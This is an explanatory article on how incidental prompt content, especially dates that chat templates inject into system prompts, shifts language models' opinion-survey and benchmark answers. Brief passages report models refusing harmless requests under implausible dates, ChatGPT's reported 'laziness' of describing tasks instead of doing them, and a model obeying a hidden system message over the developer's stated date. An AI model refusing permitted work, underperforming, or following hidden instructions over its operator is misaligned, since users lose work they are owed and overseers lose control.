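# How Dates, Question Order and Other Incidental Context Change Language Models' Survey Answers

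## How a language model answers a survey question

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. Software then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked these models opinion questions, many from questionnaires that pollsters wrote for people. Some researchers want to know what views a model expresses. Others check a model for political bias or use its answers instead of human respondents' answers.

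A language model's answers to a survey question can change with parts of the prompt unrelated to the question, such as today's date, a holiday, the previous question, or a paragraph on another subject. A survey item is one question and its answer options. Incidental context is text in the prompt that should not affect the answer, given what the evaluator wants to measure. A context effect is the change in a model's answers when only the incidental context changes. The best evidence on dates comes from tests with right answers, while the best evidence on other context comes from opinion questions. Results for one kind of question may not hold for the other.

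### From questionnaire to prompt

OpinionQA is an early and much-copied example. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models tested in the paper are long out of date, but later studies have reused both the questions and the procedure.

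One OpinionQA item asks whether a person can get through daily life today without the government gathering data on them. The options are yes, no and a refusal. Pew's respondents typically answer such an item among a hundred or so others, whereas OpinionQA presents each item on its own. To make that possible, Santurkar and colleagues rewrote items that referred to an earlier question, split lists into separate questions, and dropped items whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. According to Pew's guidance, earlier questions may influence answers to later ones. The human figures therefore reflect some context that the model's prompt lacks.

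The survey item is then written as a block of text containing the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:". The models of 2023 could take that block alone, but a current chat model often also receives a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt holds instructions from the developer or evaluator, and the user may never see it. A chat template, which is a piece of code shipped with the model, combines the system prompt and the messages into the single text that the model reads. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows one such layout for multiple-choice questions. It has a system block with a line giving the current date, then the user's turn with the question and four lettered options, and finally the assistant's turn, which begins with "Answer:". A marker opens each part, and the next token after "Answer:" is the model's answer. The date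 line was a deliberate part of that experiment, but several templates and hosting services add one automatically, so an evaluator who typed only the question may not know everything that comes before it.

### Reading off an answer

The most direct method takes the answer from the probabilities, before the model has written anything. Suppose a model gives the privacy item 44% on the letter A (yes), 36% on B (no), 4% on C (refusal) and the remaining 16% on other tokens, such as "The" or "I". Santurkar and colleagues drop C and the other tokens, then rescale A and B to sum to one. The model's response distribution for the item is then 0.44/0.80, or 55%, for yes and 45% for no. They compute the refusal rate separately, here 0.04/0.84, or about 5%.

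In the last step, Santurkar and colleagues score how closely the model's distribution matches that of human respondents. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale of options, to turn one distribution into the other. Alignment on an item is one minus the ratio of this distance to its largest possible value. If 40% of respondents had chosen yes, 15 percentage points would have to move one step, and the alignment would be 0.85. If every respondent chose "A great deal" from four ordered options, a model that put all its probability on the next option would score 0.67, and a model that put it all on "Not at all", three steps away, would score 0. On average across the items, most of the nine models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

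Reading probabilities takes some care in practice:

- Commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore flags any case in which the valid answers among the top five tokens hold less than 90% of the probability.
- Two options can begin with the same token. "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" do so for some Qwen and Llama models, and *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) multiplies the probability of "Strongly" by that of the word after it.
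- Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, closes that block empty so that the next word is the answer.

Many evaluators let the model write its answer instead. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, repeated runs give the same answer unless the input or the computation differs. If software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, answers vary between runs, and the share of each answer over, say, a thousand runs is again a response distribution. Evaluators often use a forced choice, in which the model must pick a listed option, and software can enforce this by blocking all other output. They can also let the model answer in its own words and classify the text afterwards, but classification introduces errors. Wang, Ma and colleagues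 (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that simple string matching assigned only 55% of free-text answers to the right option, while a small model they trained on hand-labelled answers reached 99%.

These methods can give different answers for the same model and item. Wang and colleagues took 414 opinion items from OpinionQA and compared the most probable letter with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed on 66.2% of items for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals account for part of the gap, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the time. A refusal that begins with "I cannot" puts its probability on "I", which the rescaling described above discards. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by probability began as a sensible way to get answers from models with no training in following instructions, because their written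 completions were hard to interpret.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between the answer they give the highest probability and the answer they write, though some have narrowed it more than others. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) collected models' numerical ratings of general statements. Qwen3-8B wrote its highest-probability rating on 95–99% of items, while an OLMo model did so on as few as 58%.

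The choice of method also affects how stable the answers are. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated answers to political surveys with eight methods and ten models. They presented the answer options in four layouts that should have made no difference, and measured how well the answers agreed across layouts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when they read the first token's probabilities, 0.74 when they forced a choice in a fixed format, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer. A context effect found with one method may be larger, smaller or absent with another.

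### What the items are for

The same privacy item can serve three purposes, and the purpose decides which parts of the prompt are incidental.

One purpose of surveying a model is to describe the views it expresses when asked. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review work that applies tests designed for people to models. They claim only that a model shows systematic patterns of response, not that it holds beliefs. A bias audit also compares the answers with a standard, such as the positions of political parties or the midpoint of a political orientation test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, note that several of the opinion-poll studies they reviewed reported a left-leaning bias.

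Simulation instead aims to reproduce how people answer. The evaluator writes a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person or group, and judges the output by how well it matches real respondents. Ahnert and colleagues did this for 4,270 participants in the 2016 American National Election Study, giving the model each person's attributes and asking for that person's vote. They state that their aim is to simulate people, not to evaluate the model.

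Whether a detail in the prompt is incidental depends on the purpose of the study. If researchers want to describe a model's views on gun ownership, a line giving the year is noise that should not change the answer. But if they are simulating the American public of 1990, the year is information the answer should reflect. Ahnert and colleagues had to change the year in their persona prompt when they went from the German election of 2017 to that of 2025. Similarly, a system prompt is incidental to a study of the underlying model, but in an audit of a chatbot as the public uses it, the operator's system prompt is part of what is being tested.

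An item's wording can also make the date relevant. One OpinionQA item begins "Since President Trump was elected", and another asks about "the year 2050, or 30 years from now". If the system prompt gives the date as 2026, the second item is inconsistent, because 2050 is only 24 years away. Even the privacy item asks about daily life "today". A date in the prompt determines what "today" means, so a model that answers differently for 1995 and 2025 may simply have understood the question. Evaluators who treat the date as incidental should first check that the meaning of their items doesn't depend on it.

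### Why stray text matters at all

Ye and colleagues write the basic operation of a language model as a conditional probability:

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, θ stands for the model's parameters, and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before the next token, including the system prompt, the date, the question and whatever the model has already written. The formula doesn't separate the question from the text around it, so all of this text can affect the answer, although training may lead a model to give irrelevant text very little weight.

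How much a small influence matters depends on how close the decision was. For each token the model first computes a score, the logit z. *JET* (2026) gives the standard formula that turns logits into probabilities: the probability of a token is e to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. When one compares two options that sum cancels out, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

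p(A) / p(B) = e^(z(A) − z(B))

The answer margin is the gap, in logits, between the first and second choice. In the privacy example, 44% against 36% is a margin of 0.2. Suppose a line of incidental text moves the margin by 0.3 against the leading option. The table shows how this shift affects two-option items with different margins.

| Margin before | Leading option before | Margin after | Same option after | Greedy answer |
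|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | −0.1 | 47.5% | reversed |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 2.7 | 93.7% | unchanged |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 4.3 | 98.7% | unchanged |

An evaluator who uses greedy decoding records a complete change of opinion in the first row and no change in the other two. One who draws a thousand samples sees "yes" answers drop from about 550 to 475 in the first row, and from about 953 to 937 in the second, which is easy to miss. If 40% of respondents chose yes, the shift in the first row would also raise the alignment score from 0.85 to 0.925, so an unrelated line of context would make the model look more representative of the public.

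When a probability is close to 0 or 1, even a sizeable change in logits barely moves it. For this reason, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, measures its effects as logit differences. In 59% of the study's examples, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1.

The margins on opinion items have to be measured for each model. They can be large even though an opinion question has no right answer that training could have pushed far ahead of the others. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, a sharper distribution than people show on contentious topics. A shift of 0.3 would rarely change the greedy answer of a model like that.

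Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found direct evidence, on questions with right answers, that a model's answer changes more easily when the options are close in probability. They gave nine models knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, changing only the date in the system prompt, and compared the answers that changed over the year with those that stayed the same. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the chosen answer had an average probability of 42% where the answer changed with the date and 84% where it did not. The answers that changed had lower average probabilities in all nine models, but the size of the gap varied. In Gemma 3 (4B), they still had an average probability of 89%, which in a two-option item would mean a margin of about 2.1 logits. Some dates must therefore shift that model's scores by much more than the 0.3 in the example, so a high probability is only a partial safeguard.

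### Disturbance and meaning

Incidental context can change an answer by two routes, which call for different remedies.

One is arbitrary disturbance, in which any change to the input slightly alters the model's internal computation and changes some close answers, whatever the new text means. The dates in the MMLU experiment seem to have acted this way. If certain dates carried relevant meaning, one would expect them to help or hurt several models at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for that pattern across three multiple-choice tests and found that a date moved the accuracy of two models in the same direction 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

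Context can also change an answer through its meaning. It suggests a time, a speaker or a topic, and the model gives an answer that fits. *ViAdminShift* (2026) shows this, again with factual questions. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and the benchmark asks which units places belong to. Under a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the outdated answer for 6% of a set of wards that the reform had absorbed into others. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model tested gave only the old answer for 80–100% of them. The date indicated which map applied, and it overrode an answer that Claude Opus 5.5 otherwise gave quite reliably, so the change did not come from a near-tie between options.

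Santurkar and colleagues deliberately steered models' answers to opinion questions by asking them to pretend to be a Democrat, or by placing a statement of party membership before the question. Most models' answers moved somewhat towards those of the named group. A sentence that hints at a speaker by accident could shift answers in the same way.

Arbitrary disturbances push some answers one way and some the other, so a questionnaire's average score may hardly change even when many single answers do. Effects of meaning tend to push related items in the same direction, so they remain after averaging. A date such as "25 December" can have both effects, because it is a string of tokens like any other date but also means Christmas. To tell the effects apart, an evaluator has to compare results, for example with those for nearby dates that lack this association or for the same date written in another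 format.

### How a small change spreads through a long answer

When a model answers with a single letter, stray text in the prompt can affect only one choice. A written answer involves many choices, and each token becomes part of the context for all the tokens that follow. For example, a model asked about government data collection might be almost equally likely to begin with "While", which leads into a balanced paragraph, or "Unfortunately", which leads into a complaint. A trivial change in the prompt can then decide which word it uses. By the time the model reaches its conclusion, the two contexts differ by far more than the original change, because each now contains a different opening argument.

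If each token of a 200-token answer had an independent 1% chance of being a near-tie between two candidates that the context reverses, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most reversals would only swap one synonym for another, but some would change the argument.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues observed this spreading effect on MMLU. When they asked Llama 3.1 (8B) to reason step by step, its accuracy varied more across dates than without this instruction, although they had expected reasoning to anchor the model in the question and reduce the date's influence. The date affected the first few tokens of the reasoning, which led to different lines of reasoning and different final answers. Repeated runs with the same date were identical, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

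Greedy decoding does not stop incidental context from changing a model's answer. It makes the answer to one exact prompt repeatable, but if a change in the prompt changes the first word of the answer, the model still generates the rest from that changed word. When an evaluator classifies free-text answers to opinion items, a small shift in the text can also become a full change in the recorded answer, because a paragraph slightly past the boundary between two options counts entirely as the second.

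## The current date in the system prompt

Software often adds the current date to a prompt, without the evaluator asking for it, so that a chatbot can handle questions that depend on the day, such as how long ago something happened. An evaluator who runs the same questionnaire with the same code on Monday and Tuesday may therefore send the model two different prompts. Two studies from 2026 measured how models' answers change when only this date changes. Both used tests with right answers rather than opinion questions.

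### How a date gets into the prompt

With an open model, whose files anyone can download and run, the date usually comes from the chat template on the evaluator's own computer. Many evaluators run such models with Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. The *Transformers documentation* lists a function that lets a template read the computer's clock, and notes that system messages often need the date. The template in *chat template.jinja*, which belongs to a model derived from Meta's Llama 3.2, uses the date supplied by the evaluator's program if there is one. Otherwise it reads the clock, or writes "26 Jul 2024" if the installed software has no clock function.

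The prompt then begins with two lines that the evaluator didn't write. One gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the month in which its training data ends, as December 2023, and the other gives today's date. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether Meta intended this, and a member of Meta's Llama team replied that it did. Another user there complained that in November the date line still read 26 July 2024, the default the template uses when it can't get the current date.

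Date lines can also appear partway through a project. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared prompts from before and after an update to the Llama 3.1 template and found that the update had added the cutoff date and today's date. An evaluator who downloaded the new version would have sent different prompts without changing any code. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked how to switch the date off because it made a model's outputs depend on the day.

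Templates differ in whether the date remains when an evaluator writes a system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the templates of six open models and found that five take the date from the system clock. IBM's Granite and the French company Mistral's model put the date in a default system message, which the evaluator's prompt replaces. In Llama 3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the date remains regardless of what the evaluator writes. OpenAI also sets a conversation start date in its example code for gpt-oss.

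Llama 3.1 is the exception among the six because its template prints 26 July 2024 unless the evaluator's program supplies another date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the template as inserting the current date, but Meta's reply in the forum discussion supports Zahran and colleagues. Both teams set the date themselves, so the disagreement doesn't affect either study's results.

The provider of a commercial model can add the date on its server, in a system prompt that the evaluator can't see. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. In *TO OPENAI*, a developer posted what they took to be the hidden text, which contained a knowledge cutoff, the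 date and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting unless the user asks for it.

An intermediary service can also add a date. The template for Qwen3, an open model, contains no date, yet Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the correct date from the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. Two researchers who survey the same open model through different hosts can therefore send it different prompts.

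Models do not always use the date an evaluator gives them. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a developer's test of an agent on scheduling tasks. The tasks were built from search results saved on one day, so the date had to stay fixed. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, then asked each for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that it had followed a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. Each model gave only one reply, but a survey researcher who asks for answers as of an earlier election could run into the same conflict, with some models answering for election day and others for the current date.

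AI laboratories publish some of their chatbots' system prompts. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page explains that the company's apps use such a prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026, has a placeholder for the date and time. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone from the date given. The prompt also allows Claude to decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue, which would affect its response to a forced-choice opinion question far more than the date would.

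These prompts apply to the apps but not to the API, so an audit of the app and an audit through the API test the model under different instructions. According to a later version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so an auditor of the app can't always reconstruct the prompt the model was given.

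### Few evaluators know which date they used

Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards. None fixes the date by default or records it as part of the results. Four keep the full prompt, but mostly in optional logs, restricted files or a temporary store. In the prompts that the Open LLM Leaderboard logged for Llama 3.2 (3B), the date was 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. The template had fallen back on its built-in date, so the leaderboard had used a fixed date by accident.

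Zahran and colleagues found 16 conference papers that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the papers gives the date, though thirteen name the type of graphics processor and ten give a decoding setting. In three cases, the released code contains a fixed date that the paper doesn't mention.

The eleven programs are for benchmarks, not opinion surveys. A survey researcher who writes a short script will usually call the same template function. If the template takes the date from the system clock, the prompt will contain the date of the run unless the script sets another date.

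### What a year of dates does to test scores

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on six datasets. They wrote the date line into the system prompt themselves and set it to each date in 2024, keeping everything else the same. To check that the date was irrelevant to the questions, they had gpt-oss (120B) classify each one, and it labeled none as depending on the current date.

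The table shows the difference in score between a model's worst and best date, in percentage points.

| Test | Task | Average of nine models | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | school science, multiple choice | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | writing Python functions | 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
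| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 7.8 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

The sixth dataset covered translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The average difference was 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on the language, and the largest was 2.8.

The differences are larger on tests that require longer answers. The first three tests depend on the probabilities of a single token, while GSM8K and HumanEval require a whole solution. Larger models are not less sensitive to the date, since the largest of the nine, gpt-oss (120B), had the widest difference on four of the five tests in the table. The date also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next (80B) came first and gpt-oss (120B) second when the date was set to 26 June 2024, and they swapped places when it was set to 27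 June.

These figures are larger than the difference an evaluator should expect between two ordinary days, because they compare the two extremes of a year. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, the worst and best dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across the year was only about half a point. The tests are also fairly small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its average difference of 4.8 points comes to about eight problems. Eight of the nine GSM8K differences are multiples of 1/132, which suggests the researchers used a sample of about 132 problems from that test. If so, each problem was worth 0.76 points.

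Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date affected calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. On the multiple-choice tests, it differed by 2.7 points on average between the best and worst dates, and by up to 6.2 points. A response distribution read from a model's probabilities may therefore also vary with the date.

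No date was generally good or bad. A date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, and it moved the same model's scores on two tests in the same direction on 51% of dates, both about what chance would produce. The researchers also looked for a trend over the year, but the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. When they left the date out, accuracy was within the range they had seen across the year. Including a date line therefore made these models' scores vary without making the models better or worse at the tests.

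Two common prompting techniques failed to remove the variation. Step-by-step reasoning increased it in the one model it was tried on. Showing the model five solved examples before each question reduced the average difference on the three multiple-choice tests only from 2.5 points to 2.3. The effect of the examples varied by model, with the difference falling from 2.1 to 1.0 for Gemma 3 (27B) but rising from 2.9 to 3.4 for Llama 3.1 (8B).

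The only commercial model in the study was GPT-5.1, which the researchers tested on the three multiple-choice datasets every day from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty, so the only date came from OpenAI's server. Scores varied most on GPQA, by 4 percentage points. Repeating a test on the same day gave the same score, which rules out random sampling as the cause. But the evidence is weaker than for the open models, because the researchers could not set the date themselves, and something else on OpenAI's servers may have changed from one day to the next.

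### Single answers change more than the total

A total score can stay the same while individual answers change, so Zahran and colleagues measured churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect. They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on 96 items from each of four benchmarks: part of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "use no commas". The models used greedy decoding, and repeated runs with the same date gave identical text.

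The researchers compared pairs of dates from a set of nine between 2024 and 2026, which they called plausible because these models could really have been evaluated on any of them. Median churn between two such dates was 6.6%, while median accuracy changed by only 2.3 percentage points. With 96 items, this means about six answers switch but the number correct changes by about two, as would happen if four answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The largest churn was 23.7%, and no combination's accuracy changed by more than 5 points on average.

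One item asked for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With the date set to 10 February 2025, Llama 3.2 (3B) calculated that 1² + 1 is 2, treated 2 as nonzero, and answered that there were no zeros. With the date set to 12 February, it wrote that the sum equals 0 and correctly answered x = 1.

Moving the date by one day, which changed exactly one token in the prompt, switched the answers to a median of 4.3% of items.

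Churn counts only switches between right and wrong, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU and GSM8K, the number of items whose answer changed was a median of 1.4 times the number that churn counted. The wording changed even more often, and depending on the model, 38% to 81% of final answers were not identical under two plausible dates.

To test whether such differences in wording mattered, Zahran and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of answers and asked which one followed the instruction better. They withheld the dates, showed each pair in both orders, and counted a winner only if GPT-5.4 chose the same answer both times. When the two answers came from different plausible dates and were not identical, it picked a winner in 61–73% of comparisons, depending on which model had produced the answers. When the two answers were identical, it never picked one. The differences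 in wording were thus large enough to affect a judgment of quality. But most pairs of different texts give some reason to prefer one, so the result doesn't show that the answers took different positions, which someone classifying free-text opinions would need to know.

### Dates far outside the present

None of the plausible dates that Zahran and colleagues tested lowered any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. To find out how much a date could lower accuracy, they searched about 3.7 million date strings, with years from 0000 to 9999, for dates that moved a model's probabilities as far as possible from those under its normal date. They then measured accuracy on items that the search hadn't used.

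Only the two Llama models' scores fell significantly. Llama 3.2 (3B) lost 18.8 points on MMLU with the date 25 February 1941 and 20.8 points on IFEval with 28 September 1963. Llama 3.1 (8B) lost 28.1 points on GSM8K with 1 May 1342 and 36.5 points on MMLU with 17 January 3846. In the other four models, the searched dates changed many individual answers but caused no significant loss.

Most of the failures were refusals. Zahran and colleagues read 41 answers in which a searched date turned a correct response from Llama 3.2 (3B) into a failure. In 61% of them, the model declined to answer, often with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that." In another 15%, it added a remark about the date that broke a formatting rule. With Llama 3.1 (8B), an automatic search for refusal phrases flagged 33 of the 36 MMLU answers that changed from right to wrong.

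The knowledge cutoff explains part of this. The Llama templates print the cutoff directly above the date, so a prompt dated 1941 places the present before the end of the model's training data. Changing the cutoff to 1900 for Llama 3.2 (3B) eliminated the loss on MMLU and reduced the loss on IFEval to 5.2 points. However, a cutoff of 3000 also reduced both losses, even though it leaves the dates in the wrong order. The exact date also matters. Llama 3.1 (8B) lost 36.5 points on MMLU with the date set to 17 January 3846, but none with 14 July of the same year.

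A researcher who simulates the public of an earlier decade might well put an old date in the prompt. When the date was 14 July of a year between 1800 and 1990, Llama 3.2 (3B) lost 5 to 21 points on IFEval. The researcher could mistake refusals for a change in opinion, or lose items without noticing. The method of reading answers would also matter. When Zahran and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the model write, the 1941 date lowered the MMLU score by 5.2 points rather than 18.8.

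The researchers also tested refusals directly, with 100 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, as opinion items on drugs or violence can. No plausible date changed any model's refusal rate significantly, but the rate for Llama 3.2 (3B) rose from 6% to 22% with the implausible 1941 date.

### Is the date worse than other sources of noise?

Even with greedy decoding, a model's output can depend on technical settings outside the prompt. One is the batch size, the number of prompts a computer processes together. Another is numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each value. Both change how the computer rounds intermediate results, which can change the token the model picks when the top two are almost equally likely.

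Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date affected the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU more than hardware and inference settings did. The standard deviation of accuracy, as a percentage of the mean, was 0.78% for the date, 0.61% for batch size, 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.48% for the model of graphics processor. Rewording the system prompt also gave 0.78%, and changing the order of the answer options gave 0.75%.

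By contrast, Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day had about the same effect as changing the batch size from 32 to 8. Median churn was 4.3% for the date change and 4.2% for the batch size change. Separating the churn by model makes the two results easier to reconcile. The table gives the average percentage of items that switched between correct and incorrect.

| Model | Batch size | Next day | Two plausible dates |
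|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the effects of date and batch size using one Llama model and a whole year of dates. For both Llama models in the table, switching between two dates that may be months or years apart also changes more answers than changing the batch size, while moving the date by one day changes fewer. For the other four models, all three changes have about the same effect. The papers therefore agree about Llama over long periods, but the date doesn't matter more than batch size for models in general.

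Llama models react less to a single day because their output depends largely on the month. Zahran and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.2 (3B) gave under each real date from 2024 to 2026 with those it gave under 14 July 2026. January dates shifted the probabilities five times as far as a typical date did. This may be because January is close to the December knowledge cutoff in the template or because it is far from July, but the researchers could not tell which. For Mistral's model, the year mattered most.

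There is little sign that models treat the date as a special kind of text. In a preliminary test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the user's location in the system prompt instead and saw differences of a similar size. Unlike a batch size, however, the date changes without anyone altering it, so a template that inserts the current date produces a new prompt every day unless the evaluator sets a fixed date.

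### From right answers to opinions

The date gets into the prompt the same way whatever the evaluator asks, so an opinion survey is as exposed to it as a mathematics test. The finding that uncertain answers change most should also apply to surveys, since it depends on the gap between the probabilities a model gives its options, not on whether the options are true. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the date had the least effect on ARC-Challenge, where the models were most accurate and their probabilities most reliable. Answers should likewise be fairly stable on a questionnaire where the gaps between a model's options are large.

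The 6.6% figure cannot be applied directly to opinion items. It counts switches between right and wrong answers in six small and medium-sized models, and opinion items have no wrong answers. A closer comparison is with all changes of answer on MMLU and GSM8K, which were more frequent than those switches. Even then, the rate on opinion items would depend on the model's margins on those items, which neither study measured.

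Changes in opinion answers also may not cancel out. Suppose a political questionnaire has 100 items, each scored −1 for a left-leaning answer and +1 for a right-leaning one, and the final score is their average. If a new date switches seven answers, four to the right and three to the left, the score moves by 0.02. If all seven switch in the same direction, it moves by 0.14. Unlike the benchmark questions, items about the current government or the economy can depend on the date, so their answers may shift in the same direction.

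Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that no date was consistently better, but this finding applies only to accuracy. A date that doesn't affect a model's accuracy on science questions could still make its answers more conservative or more religious, or make them express more worry about the economy. Their tests had no questions that could have shown such an effect.

Some survey findings, such as that a model supports a wealth tax, rest on a single item. Churn can change these findings even if the changes cancel out across a whole questionnaire, because there are no other answers to offset a change in that one. Short questionnaires have a similar problem. On a ten-item scale scored in the same way, one changed answer moves the average by 0.2.

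## Seasons, holidays and years as cues

In the benchmark tests, dates seem to have acted as arbitrary changes to the prompt. But a date may also affect answers through its meaning. December suggests winter and Christmas, and 1995 suggests a public with different views from today's. Only the research on stated years includes a large test with opinion questions. The best-known claim about such effects concerns the length of computer code, and the experiments on days and months used history questions.

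### The "winter break" claim

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Its answers were shorter than before, and it sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's API, in an experiment that Willison quotes in full. Lynch asked the model to write a piece of machine learning code without using libraries. In the system prompt he told it that the month was either May or December, and he collected 477 completions for each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. Lynch gives no unit, but the figures are almost certainly characters, since GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens. According to a t-test, which compares two averages, the probability of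 so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in four million.

The difference was small compared with the variation between completions. The test result implies a standard deviation of around 630 characters, so the two months differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen May completion would have been longer than a randomly chosen December one about 59% of the time.

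Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed the result. He pointed out that the lengths of ChatGPT's responses don't follow a normal distribution, and argued that this made Lynch's test invalid (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). He ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

Arawjo's null result matters more than his objection to the t-test. With 477 completions in each group, the averages are almost normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't, so the shape of the distribution is unlikely to explain such a strong result. How much the null result matters depends on how many completions it was based on, which van der Watt doesn't report. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation requires about 140 completions for each month.

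A bigger problem with Lynch's experiment is that it used only one prompt for each month. However many completions he collected, he could show only that these two prompts led to different lengths. Zahran and colleagues later found that moving the date by a single day changes some of a model's answers, so any two dates may produce a difference that has nothing to do with the season. To show a seasonal effect, Lynch would have needed many dates from each month, with each date counted as one observation. To separate the effect of winter from that of the holidays, he could also have told the model that the user was in Australia, where Christmas falls in summer.

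The users' complaints are even weaker evidence, because the model may have changed between spring and December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the winter-break hypothesis "not proven" and reported OpenAI's reply that the behaviour wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had already seen the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 change substantially over three months, and some experts suspected routine fine-tuning was the cause. Lynch at least avoided this problem by changing only the prompt.

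Even if the winter break effect were confirmed, we could infer little from it about how models answer opinion items. A model that writes less in December might leave out qualifications when it answers in its own words, and a classifier might then record a firmer opinion. This couldn't happen with forced-choice items, because the length of the answer can't vary.

### Guessing the year from a day or a month

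Questions that name a month or a day but no year give clearer evidence that models respond to what a date means. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal tests of this kind, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with no system prompt. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in the title, although Obama left office in January 2017. It also answered "Yes" for other months and for George Washington. When asked for one word on the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, it answered "Enslaved", although most people would take "in June" to mean the most recent June.

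GPT-4.1 put about 100% of the probability on yes when asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, but only 20% when the date was the 12th of December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model probably took the first date to refer to that year. If "100%" means at least 99%, changing the day moved the answer by about 6 logits or more, enough to reverse even a large answer margin, which an arbitrary disturbance would rarely do. But the post's author admits picking the Germany example partly for its effect, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave yes about 50% for both dates.

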